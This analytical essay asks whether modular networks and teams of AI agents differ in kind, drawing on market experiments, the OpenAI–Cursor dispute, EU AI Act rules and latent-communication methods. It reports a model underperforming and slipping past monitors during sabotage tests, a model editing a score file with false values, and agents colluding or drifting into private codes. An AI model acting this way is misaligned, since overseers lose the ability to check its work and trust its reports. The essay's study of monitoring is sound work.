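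A common payoff can even cause collusion. Suppose one agent writes reports, another reviews them, and each earns a point for every report the reviewer approves. If 20 of 100 reports contain errors, each agent earns 80 points when the reviewer rejects the faulty reports and 100 when it approves everything. Rewarding the reviewer for errors it finds would restore its incentive to catch them, but the two agents would then have different goals. Designers sometimes want separate goals, as in Drexler's example of a service that criticises another service's plan.

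### One model on both sides of a deal

Separate goals are easiest to see when the agents represent different people (their principals). Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 of the company's employees each had a Claude agent buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted and turned the answers into their agent's system prompt. Each employee had $100 to spend, and the agents bargained without consulting the employees.

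In the version that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so the buyers' and sellers' agents had identical parameters. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In one negotiation, the seller's agent asked $75 for an old folding bicycle, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65.

Haggling like this makes sense only between agents with different goals. If the seller values the bicycle at s and the buyer values it at b, a sale at price p gives the seller a gain of p − s and the buyer a gain of b − p. These gains add up to b − s whatever the price, so two agents each rewarded with this sum would care only whether the sale happened.

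Anthropic also ran two versions of the market in which each person had an even chance of being represented by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and did not tell the employees until the end. For the same items, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, which are large differences given the median price of $12. The employees did not notice. They gave deals by the two models average fairness scores of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced. The participants were volunteers and colleagues who traded cheap goods, so the stakes were lower than in most real markets.

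The agents on the financial-report team shared both an operator and a goal. In the experiment, Anthropic also ran every agent, but the agents served 69 people with different interests, so agents can have separate goals without having separate operators.

An agent can also serve its principal badly without favouring the other side. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents shopped for consumers and others sold for competing businesses. Frontier models came close to the best possible result only when search was ideal. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, compares agents with a game-theoretic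 solution. The comparison shows whether an agent creates value, hands it to the other side, or destroys it by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than none.

### Whether a prompt gives a goal or only a role

A sceptic could say that the Claude agents had no separate goals and were only playing parts, just as an actor playing Macbeth does not want to be king. In experiments such as *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), where one language model acts as the buyer and another as the seller of real consumer products, only the instructions put the agents on opposite sides.

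Some of Anthropic's results support the sceptic. Some employees told their agents to bargain aggressively, and this had no statistically significant effect on whether their goods sold or on what they paid. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Claude did follow instructions about style, and one agent bargained throughout as an exasperated cowboy at its owner's request. The prompts seem to have changed the agents' manner more than their results. One seller's agent also didn't respond as a determined rival would. When a buyer's agent said it was shopping for a present for itself, the seller's agent expressed delight that the goods would go to "a fellow Claude".

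But the prompts did determine which side each agent took. If Anthropic had swapped the two prompts in the bicycle negotiation, the instance that argued for a higher price would presumably have argued for a lower one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also cites a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues in which the results of delegated negotiations still varied considerably depending on who had delegated them. A principal can lose $10 to the other side whether or not the other side's agent "really" wanted the money.

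A goal that comes from a prompt lasts only until an operator replaces the prompt, but a habit from training, such as o3's tendency to trade information, can appear under any prompt, including one that asks for the opposite. Two instances of one model on opposite sides of a deal therefore have different assignments but the same trained habits, and a safety team would need to test for both.

### Conflicting aims inside one network

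Separate goals are not confined to separate agents. In actor-critic training, a common form of reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the reward for each one. Developers often build the two as branches of a single network. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as scored by the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic as scored by how close that prediction comes to the real reward R:

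actor's score = Q(A)

critic's score = −(R − Q(A))²

Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 5 for one action and 2 for another. The actor picks the first and scores 5. If the real reward is 3, the critic scores −(3 − 5)² = −4. The critic's overestimate raises the actor's score but lowers its own. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm therefore finds two agents with different goals in what a developer may regard as one learning system.

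If the researcher leaves out the critic's predictions and records only the action, the resulting state and the reward, the pair appears as one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. They reject a third, in which only the critic is an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. They conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the researcher includes.

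The aims in an ordinary language model conflict in a weaker sense. Training may reward a model both for being helpful and for refusing dangerous requests, and the two rewards can pull the same parameter in opposite directions. But gradient descent adjusts every part to improve the combined score, as in the version of the game that rewarded both agents with the sum. This produces a compromise, and no part gains by withholding information from another.

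A group can also have goals. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents could form collectives that, like corporations, have different aims from their members. Following Kenton and colleagues' criterion, an experimenter could look for such an aim by changing what the group's output achieves and seeing whether the group as a whole changes its behavior, even if every member's instructions stay the same.

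## Who runs each part

One operator can run agents with different goals, as in Anthropic's employee market, and two companies sometimes run parts that work towards one result. Who runs a part is therefore separate from what goal it has, and the choice of operator limits which safety measures anyone can take.

### The powers of an operator

The operator of a part has up to four powers over it. It can inspect the part by reading its parameters, activations or logs, and change it by retraining it or giving it new instructions and tools. It can stop a running copy, or withdraw the part so that customers can no longer use it. The operator also has to answer for the part to customers, regulators and courts, which is hard to do without these powers.

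Often no single organisation has all of this. Many products send their users' questions to another company's model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The two companies then divide the powers roughly as follows:

| | Company that owns the model | Company that sells the product |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Parameters, activations and any requests it may keep | Its own instructions, the requests and the replies |
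| Change | Parameters and safety classifiers | Instructions, tools and the choice of model |
| Stop | Any customer's requests | Its own requests |
| Withdraw | The model, from one customer or all of them | The model, from its own product |
| Answer for | The model | The product |

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses much of the control listed in the left-hand column, because it cannot stop or withdraw a copy that runs on someone else's server.

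Operators and goals combine in four ways:

| | Same goal | Different goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Same operator** | One company's four agents write a financial report | Anthropic's agents haggle on behalf of different employees |
| **Different operators** | Two companies train one model together | A shopper's agent and a shop's agent, each run by its own company, bargain over a price |

The example of joint training is real. Fortune (2026) quotes a statement in which SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, reported training a model for several months with Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor. The two were separate companies with a shared aim, at least for that model. SpaceX then bought Cursor, which moved the pair into the top row of the table, although a purchase does not change a model's parameters.

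These arrangements need different precautions. Anthropic could read both sides' instructions in its market and stop any deal, though a buyer might not want it to have that control. Two partners who want the same result have little reason to deceive each other, but if one finds a fault in the other's part, it can only ask for a repair or stop using it.

### What a contract leaves open

Economists have studied a similar question about companies. Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that companies exist because buying everything on the market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a contract for each exchange. Inside a company, a manager can direct an employee instead, within agreed limits. A company that needs web searches for its financial reports faces the same choice between running agent B itself and buying searches from another firm.

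Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that no contract can cover every situation. The parties can write down some rights over an asset, such as who may use a machine on which days. Grossman and Hart call all the other rights the residual rights of control and define the asset's owner as the party that has them, so the owner decides whatever the contract doesn't cover.

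Ownership matters even if no dispute arises, because it affects what each side is willing to invest. Suppose a software company could spend $30 million adapting its editor to one supplier's model, which would add $50 million in value if the supplier keeps the model available. The adaptation is too complicated to specify in a contract beforehand. Once the company has spent the money, the supplier can threaten to retire the model unless it gets a share of the added value. If they split the $50 million evenly, the software company receives $25 million, which is $5 million less than it spent. A company that foresees this will not adapt its editor, and a net gain of $20 million is lost.

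If the software company owned the model, it would keep the whole $50 million and make the investment. But the model's developers would then have the weaker position and less reason to improve the model. Under Grossman and Hart's theory, the side whose investment matters more should therefore be the owner, even though the other side will invest too little.

Unlike a machine, an AI model can run in many places at once. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a software company can keep its own copy, and the developer retiring the model no longer threatens the company's investment. A product that can easily switch between suppliers is also less vulnerable.

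### OpenAI and Cursor

A 2026 dispute showed how these rights work in practice. Cursor let programmers choose among its own models and those from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14. SpaceX also owned the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's.

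Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company intended to end the contract and proposed a shutoff date of November 12. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owned both Twitter and xAI.

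OpenAI cancelled under a contract term that gave it a limited time to do so after a change of control. It also decided not to supply Cursor with future models, including Astra, its most advanced model. The contract is not public, but if it made no promise about future models, OpenAI had a residual right to withhold them, which it held simply because it owned them.

The change-of-control clause fits Grossman and Hart's theory well. A purchase may not immediately change a company's product or staff, but it does change who makes the decisions that the contract leaves open. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and stated no complaint about its behavior, but objected to the new owner.

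Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor also had some control, since it could have chosen an earlier end date. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reports that Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, but also complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI as "neutral infrastructure".

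According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), users could have kept chat and ordinary agent requests by supplying their own OpenAI API keys, at extra cost, but not autocomplete, background agents or Cursor's automatic choice of model. In most of the functions they would have lost, Cursor's software, rather than the user, decides when to call a model.

OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On November 12, it extended access without a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build", to keep OpenAI's models in the editor and add Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Restricting the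 use of outputs may matter because a competitor could train its own model on those outputs, but OpenAI did not give that reason.

OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind either. Clubic repeats guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before listing its shares, and that SpaceX hoped to gain OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. The outcome is unsurprising under the theory. Both sides stood to gain from a deal, so the threat to withdraw led to new terms. Without the financial details, nobody outside the two companies can tell which side gave up more.

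### Models and systems in EU law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for models and for the systems that contain them. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is the working product, such as a chatbot with its interface, instructions and safety filters. The Act puts most duties on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a model or system (or has one developed) and places it on the market under its own name.

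The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for the first category. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on numbers) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

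#### Who becomes the provider

If a company puts another company's model into a product, each company is normally responsible for its own part. For example, OpenAI is the provider of GPT-6 Astra, and a company that sells an editor that uses Astra is the provider of the editor. A company that builds a product on its own model has both sets of duties.

The supplier can shift some of this responsibility with a clear statement. If an American developer supplies a model outside the EU and its customer sells a product containing it in the EU, the developer is still the model's provider unless it has unequivocally excluded use in the EU. If it has, the customer becomes the provider.

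The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵.

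A company that cannot know or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example, such a company would become the provider with a sixth of the computation it would otherwise take. A company that becomes the provider by modifying a model has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. For a systemic-risk model such as this one, it must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

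It can also be unclear who modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, so the customer supplies the examples but never holds the weights. The European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would make the law depend on one of the operator powers.

The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text of that part of the Act, gives the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess whether a person should get a loan. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended use of another system to a high-risk one. The earlier provider is then no longer the provider of that system but must help the new one, for example by sharing known failure modes and giving access for testing. It can avoid this duty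 by clearly specifying in advance that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

#### Merged models, routers and chains of agents

These rules are hard to apply to merged models. The European Commission acknowledges that merging weights makes it difficult to say where one model ends, and it treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model. If a company averages two fine-tuned copies of its own base model, the result is therefore still legally that model. If the company pre-trained the two models separately, the passage leaves unclear whether the merged model is a continuation of one, both or neither.

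The one-third criterion is a poor guide when an outsider merges models. The European Commission justified it on the grounds that modifications typically train a model on more data, but averaging involves no training. The criterion also refers to a single original model, and a merge has at least two. The broader test of significant change seems more suitable, since merging two apparently safe models can produce a dangerous one. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure as the condition itself, whereas the guidelines call it indicative.

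When several organisations contribute parts to one model, as FlexOlmo lets data owners do, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider. A hospital could then withdraw its expert module from a model that another organisation is responsible for.

Responsibility is easier to assign for a router product. The name "GPT-5" covered several models and a router, but sharing a name does not make them one model in law, and the provider must document each model it places on the market. The router only picks models, so it is probably part of the system and not a general-purpose model itself. On this reading, OpenAI could change how the product behaves by sending more questions to a cheaper model, without changing any of the models. For a product like Cursor's editor, which calls models from several companies, the same reading makes each company the provider of its own models, and the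 editor has a separate provider.

Legal responsibility for a chain of agents depends heavily on whether someone assembled it. Suppose the company in the financial-report example sells a similar team that assesses individual loan applicants, with a search firm running agent B and a cloud provider running agent D. The company sells the team under its own name, so it is the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25 also requires it to have written agreements with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. That requirement does not cover suppliers of free and open-source tools, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

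The Act gives much less guidance if the agents find one another while working, as in the patchwork hypothesis. Each agent may have a provider, but perhaps nobody developed the combination or placed it on the market. The person or company that started the first agent might count as a deployer, meaning someone who uses a system under their own authority. Article 25 can turn deployers into providers if they modify a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, but it is doubtful that someone who made one request has "modified" a chain of agents they never saw.

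The European Commission may still clarify some of this. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, its AI Office was still writing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, and the high-risk rules will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

### Control in practice

A single operator may own its agents without controlling them in practice. OpenAI had all the powers listed above over the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and it had meant to keep them isolated. Those powers did not help while OpenAI was unaware of what the agents were doing.

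This is a good argument against treating a single operator as proof of control, but the number of operators still matters once someone notices a problem. OpenAI could stop its agents without asking anybody's permission. In the loan team, if the company discovers that agent B is passing on malicious instructions from web pages, it can stop using B. But it cannot stop the search firm from running B for other customers or inspect B's parameters to find the fault.

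The objection also applies in reverse, because separate operators can give each other some of the missing powers by contract. For example, a customer can gain the right to test a supplier's agent, or to be notified before the supplier withdraws it. Under Article 25, the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts. A technical standard could extend similar duties to operators that have never dealt with each other, such as by requiring every agent to obey a common stop signal. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes that separate bodies write the rules, carry out the work and judge disputes, using contracts on a blockchain that his foundation promotes.

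A contractual promise gives a company less protection than direct control, however, because the owner of a model can cut off a customer at once, while a customer whose supplier breaks a contract may have to go to court. OpenAI already had terms of service that applied to xAI, and it turned to withdrawal in August because, by its account, xAI broke them. In December, it accepted new contractual protections, and Constantin reports that OpenAI said technical progress by both teams made the agreement possible. Neither company has described that work, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI gained a new way to detect or block misuse, or mainly a stronger promise from SpaceX.

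## What passes between the parts, and who can read it

A company can check what a supplier's agent sends only if someone on its side can read the messages, whatever its contract allows. People also often use readability to tell agents from modules. *Adaptive Orchestration of Modular Generative Information Access Systems* (Hoveyda, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2025) contrasts mixture-of-experts models, whose parts exchange vectors, with systems of separately designed modules that exchange natural language and are therefore easier to interpret.

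This contrast does not always hold, so the point where messages become readable does not reliably mark the boundary of a system. Engineers have built teams of models that exchange internal states, and researchers can now read some of what happens inside a single model.

### Four interfaces and their capacity

The capacity of an interface is the most information that one message can carry. In bits, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages the interface allows. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

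An activation vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so it takes nearly 4,000 tokens to match the capacity of one vector.

A KV cache, the stored keys and values from every attention layer, is larger still. For each token, the small open model Mistral-7B stores 2 × 8 × 128 numbers in each of its 32 layers, or about a million bits. Structured messages, which follow a fixed format with named fields, can be very small. A field that allows only "buy", "hold", "sell" or "unknown" carries at most two bits.

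| Interface | Smallest unit | Capacity | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | One vector of 4,096 numbers | 65,536 bits | The model's parameters and special tools |
| KV cache | Keys and values for one token | About 1 million bits | The model's parameters and special tools |
| Free text | One token | 16.6 bits | The language |
| Structured message | One field with four permitted values | 2 bits | The format's specification |

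*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) mentions two protocols for structured messages, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, which standardise how agents use tools and communicate. It describes rigid templates as too inflexible for open-ended collaboration, but the rigidity is useful to a safety team. If agent C in the financial-report team may send agent D only numbers in named fields, software can reject anything else, including a malicious instruction copied from a web page. Adding a field for free-form notes would let the instruction through.

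### Why capacity is not information

Suppose agent C has to tell agent D whether a company made a profit, and both answers are equally likely. The message gives D one bit about the profit whether it is a word or a vector of 65,536 bits.

Text also carries less than its capacity, because readers can partly predict it. For a model with a perplexity of 20, each token carries log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits on average, compared with a capacity of 16.6.

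A receiver must also be able to use the numbers it gets. Fu and colleagues compared the caches of two models from the same family, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and found them far apart in the space of possible caches. The large model's cache fell within the small model's range only after a trained network had translated it.

When the receiver is a copy of the sender's model, sending it a cache instead of the text the cache was computed from saves the time of processing that text. The cache adds information only if the sender did some reasoning that isn't in the text.

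### Agents that exchange internal states

#### Cache-to-Cache

Cache-to-Cache, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, connects two different models, a sharer and a receiver:

1. Both models read the question, and each builds its own KV cache.
2. For each layer of the receiver, a small trained network called a fuser takes the receiver's cache and the cache from a matching layer of the sharer, and computes a correction.
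3. A learned gate determines whether the software adds the correction to the receiver's cache in that layer.
4. The receiver writes the answer from the corrected cache, and the sharer writes nothing.

Fu and colleagues froze both models and trained only the fuser, using the ordinary prediction loss on the receiver's answers. They measured accuracy and speed on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions. The receiver (Qwen3-0.6B) scored 35.5% alone, 41.0% with a written analysis from the sharer, a similarly small model, and 42.9% with the sharer's cache. Each question took 1.6 seconds with the written analysis, including 1.3 seconds for the sharer to write it, and 0.45 seconds with the cache.

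With three different sharers, accuracy averaged 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than with text. The largest speed-up, a factor of 14, came with a sharer that often ignored instructions and wrote very long outputs, so it is weak evidence of the speed-up in normal use.

Fu and colleagues also paired the receiver with a copy of itself. Averaged over four benchmarks, this pairing scored 4.9 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning of the receiver, and using a different model as the sharer scored 6.4 points higher. They reasonably conclude that the different model contributes knowledge of its own, but about three quarters of the gain did not depend on that knowledge.

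#### Latent collaboration

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) removed text from the agents' own reasoning as well. Their agents are copies of one model with different roles, such as planner and critic. At each step, the software multiplies the model's last-layer activation by a matrix that makes it resemble an ordinary input, then feeds it back in instead of drawing a token. After up to 80 steps, the next agent receives the whole KV cache, and only the last agent writes text.

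Across nine benchmarks, agents working in sequence were on average 2.8% more accurate than their text-based versions, and a team of specialists with a summariser was 4.6% more accurate. Both arrangements were about four times as fast as their text-based versions. Some of the accuracy gains are very small. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, one sequential team scored 66.7% and its text-based version 63.3%, a difference of one problem.

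Much of the saving comes from having only one agent write. On those problems, the latent team wrote 10,593 tokens, about as many as a single agent working alone (11,263), while the text team wrote 32,092.

Zou and colleagues also give a much larger theoretical figure, that latent reasoning can be 377 times as efficient as text for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. This number matches a ratio of capacities. If each of the 4,096 numbers in a vector takes one of three values, the vector can hold 4,096 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6,500 bits, which is 377 times the 17.2 bits of a token from Qwen3's vocabulary.

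#### AAFLOW+

Sarker, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *[AAFLOW+] Stateful Operator Abstraction with Zero-Copy Distributed KV Cache Orchestration*, use cache transfer only to save time. If 16 copies of a model need the same long document, one copy reads it and the software sends its cache to the others. The software first checks that the models, tokenisers and text positions match, and sends text instead if they don't.

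Sarker and colleagues measured how long two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, took to read and write, and how large their caches were. Their main results come from a cost model based on these measurements. In the cost model, agents start replying up to 50 times sooner than with one text-based system, and 16 agents need up to 7.6 times less computation than with the closest rival.

The main calculations assume a network that moves 25 gigabytes per second. At 10 gigabits per second, a twentieth of that speed, rereading the text could be better for five of the eight text lengths. The model also assigns AAFLOW+ the same time for two agents as for one, because it treats them as running in parallel, but nearly doubles the closest rival's time. Part of the advantage therefore seems to come from how the model counts time. Sarker and colleagues did not test answer quality. Each reply was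 only 64 tokens long, and longer replies would reduce the benefit because the method speeds up reading but not writing.

*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, covers attempts to connect models from different families without training a translator for each pair. One such attempt feeds one model's reasoning into another through the second model's image input.

### Whether the joined agents are still two

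In the sequential team of Zou and colleagues, the second agent, a critic, has the same parameters as the first, a planner, and starts with everything the planner computed. They prove that the critic's output is the same as if it had received the planner's output directly. This is close to the case where one agent can reproduce a whole team, so the planner and the critic are better described as stages of one computation.

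The 16 copies in AAFLOW+ start from a shared cache, which the software splits into one branch per copy. Each copy then adds text that the others never receive.

Cache-to-Cache is harder to classify because its two models have different parameters, could have different owners, and can each answer alone. But a trained fuser adds the sharer's contribution, through a gate, to the receiver's internal numbers, much as an expert's output is added to the residual stream. The fuser works only for the pair it was trained on, so replacing either model would normally mean training a new fuser. In these respects, the pair resembles a single modular network.

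An operator also loses the chance to correct the sharer's message. In the text version, someone can read the 80-token analysis and fix it before it reaches the receiver, which matters because Fu and colleagues found cases in which a mistaken sharer misled the receiver. They suggest that sending caches could improve privacy by exposing less content, but that content would be as hard for an overseer to read as for a snooper.

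### Messages that drift into private codes

The text that agents exchange can also become unreadable. Agents trained by Foerster and colleagues developed a binary code for digits, and Hanabi agents trained together in one run developed private meanings for their hints.

A reward for task success alone gives agents no reason to prefer ordinary English. If every agent in a team swaps the meanings of "rise" and "fall" in both writing and reading, the team's score stays the same, just as a network computes the same function after its hidden units change places. English is therefore only one of a huge number of codes, each assigning the same meanings to different words, that would score equally. If the developer also penalizes the team for every token, a terse private code can score higher than a clear sentence.

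Teams of language models start with a shared language, so they would have to drift away from it. The evidence that they do is much weaker than the evidence from agents that started with no language.

A developer can limit drift by freezing the reader, because an agent whose parameters don't change can't learn a new code. Kimi K2.5's developer reportedly froze the subagents for other reasons, but doing so would also have forced the director to write instructions they already understood. But the writer could still discover odd phrases that happen to work on a frozen reader.

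### Readable text that misleads

A readable message can still be false. If agent C writes "I checked these figures against the filing", a reader would need a record of C's tool use to know whether C opened the filing.

The same problem arises inside a single model. A reasoning model's chain of thought is a text interface between successive steps of one network, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this method valuable but "fragile".

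OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitoring a model through its written reasoning has become less reliable. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as saying that Astra's monitorability is "significantly lower" than Sol's at most output lengths.

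Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing, so it shows what Astra can do, but not how often Astra would do it without being told. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

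If the flags came partly from reading the model's reasoning, a model whose reasoning reveals less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI does not say in the overview what the flags were based on.

OpenAI found no evidence of steganography, or hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It concludes that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a model without a hidden code must write out longer reasoning where a monitor can read it.

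This gives less protection when a model can work out more before it has to write. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once on the same activations and so can do more computation per token. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning.

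### Reading activations

#### The Jacobian lens

Researchers have made some progress in reading activations directly. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe one method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation would change the final layer's activations at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts to remove effects specific to one text. This gives one matrix J per layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J, rescale the result and apply W, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token:

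word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The tokens with the highest scores form a readable list. For example, Claude can complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" without writing the word "spider". Anthropic's research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the lens shows "spider" partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6", so the list included a step that the answer depended on.

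The lens can also reveal a mismatch between a model's activations and its text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then forced its reply to begin with the option it had not preferred. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model argued for the forced option. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system it was working on. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model wrote the false values.

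#### What the lens leaves out

The readable patterns account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable. The lens also misses concepts that need more than one token, unless researchers extend the method. Its output is a list of words, so an overseer who sees "fake" must still work out what the word refers to.

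The readable part matters more than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of concepts into a readable part, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They then tried to change which item the model named by swapping one part or the other, at equal strength. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the readable part and 5% when they swapped the rest. When they suppressed the readable patterns altogether, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

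Other behaviour doesn't depend on the readable part. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens patterns, Claude identified a Spanish passage as French but continued it in fluent Spanish. A harmful habit might also operate without appearing in the lens if a model had practised it often enough.

Tests on deliberately corrupted models are encouraging but easier than real monitoring. In one test, a model trained to cheat was given ordinary coding requests, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of its replies. It showed almost no such words for an uncorrupted model. The researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour to expect and counted words from a list about deception, but an overseer looking for an unknown fault would not know which words to count.

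### What an overseer can check without the maker's help

Whether people can read what passes between the parts determines which checks an overseer can make alone, but it does not show whether the parts form one system or several. Written reasoning connects the steps of a single model, and caches can connect two models with different parameters.

For example, a search firm may run agent B in the financial-report team. If B sends text, the company that receives it can compare every quoted figure with the original filing, even if B's reasoning is hidden or misleading. If B sends a structured message, software can do much of the comparison.

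If B sends activations or a cache, the company needs access to a model's parameters to begin reading them. An open model provides that access. Anthropic has published code for the lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The developer of a closed model such as Claude keeps the parameters, so an outside auditor would have to obtain access or rely on the developer's own readings.

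## Is the distinction only a matter of degree?

Engineers have built many systems that fall between a mixture-of-experts model and a team of agents, such as models joined through their caches or one model whose experts have different owners. So it may seem that small changes could turn either kind of system into the other, and that any line between them is arbitrary.

### The argument from small steps

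Start with a mixture-of-experts model and change one thing at a time:

1. The router picks one expert for the whole question, instead of several for every token in every layer.
2. Developers train the experts separately.
3. The experts exchange text instead of activations.
4. Each expert gets its own memory and tools.
5. Different companies take over different experts.
6. Each company rewards its expert for a different result.

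The model has become a group of agents that work for rival companies. The argument then runs as follows:

- The mixture-of-experts model is one system with parts.
- Each change is small.
- A small change never makes a difference in kind.
- Therefore the group of agents does not differ in kind from the model.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so the premises need testing.

Whether each change is small depends on what we measure. Picking one expert per question takes only a minor edit to the router, but it requires each expert to be a complete model. A defender of the argument can split this change into smaller ones, for example by adding attention layers to each expert one at a time.

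Access to tools is harder to divide into small steps. An engineer can edit one line in a settings file to let an agent that reads web pages also run code, which makes malicious instructions on those pages far more dangerous. The argument depends on changes with small effects, but several of the listed changes are small only in that they are easy to make.

### Vague borders

The premise that a small change never makes a difference in kind leads to the ancient paradox of the heap. A person who is 150 cm tall is short. If one more millimetre never makes a short person stop being short, then repeating that step 500 times would "prove" that a person who is 200 cm tall is short.

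Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, but hardly any of them accept its conclusion. Some think there is an exact height at which a person stops being short, though nobody can know what it is. Others think "this person is short" becomes slightly less true with each added millimetre. So a chain of small changes can't show that modular networks and teams of agents are the same.

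Short people differ from tall ones, but height is a matter of degree. If every difference between modules and agents were like height, the distinction between them would be useful but still only one of degree. Anyone who claims it is more than that has to find a change from one to the other that has no intermediate stages.

### Changes without intermediate stages

The clearest case of a sharp change is a change of owner, such as SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which took effect on a single day. Control is less clear-cut, since a contract can give a customer some of an owner's powers. But for any particular decision, such as whether to stop agent B tonight, a company either can act alone or has to ask someone else.

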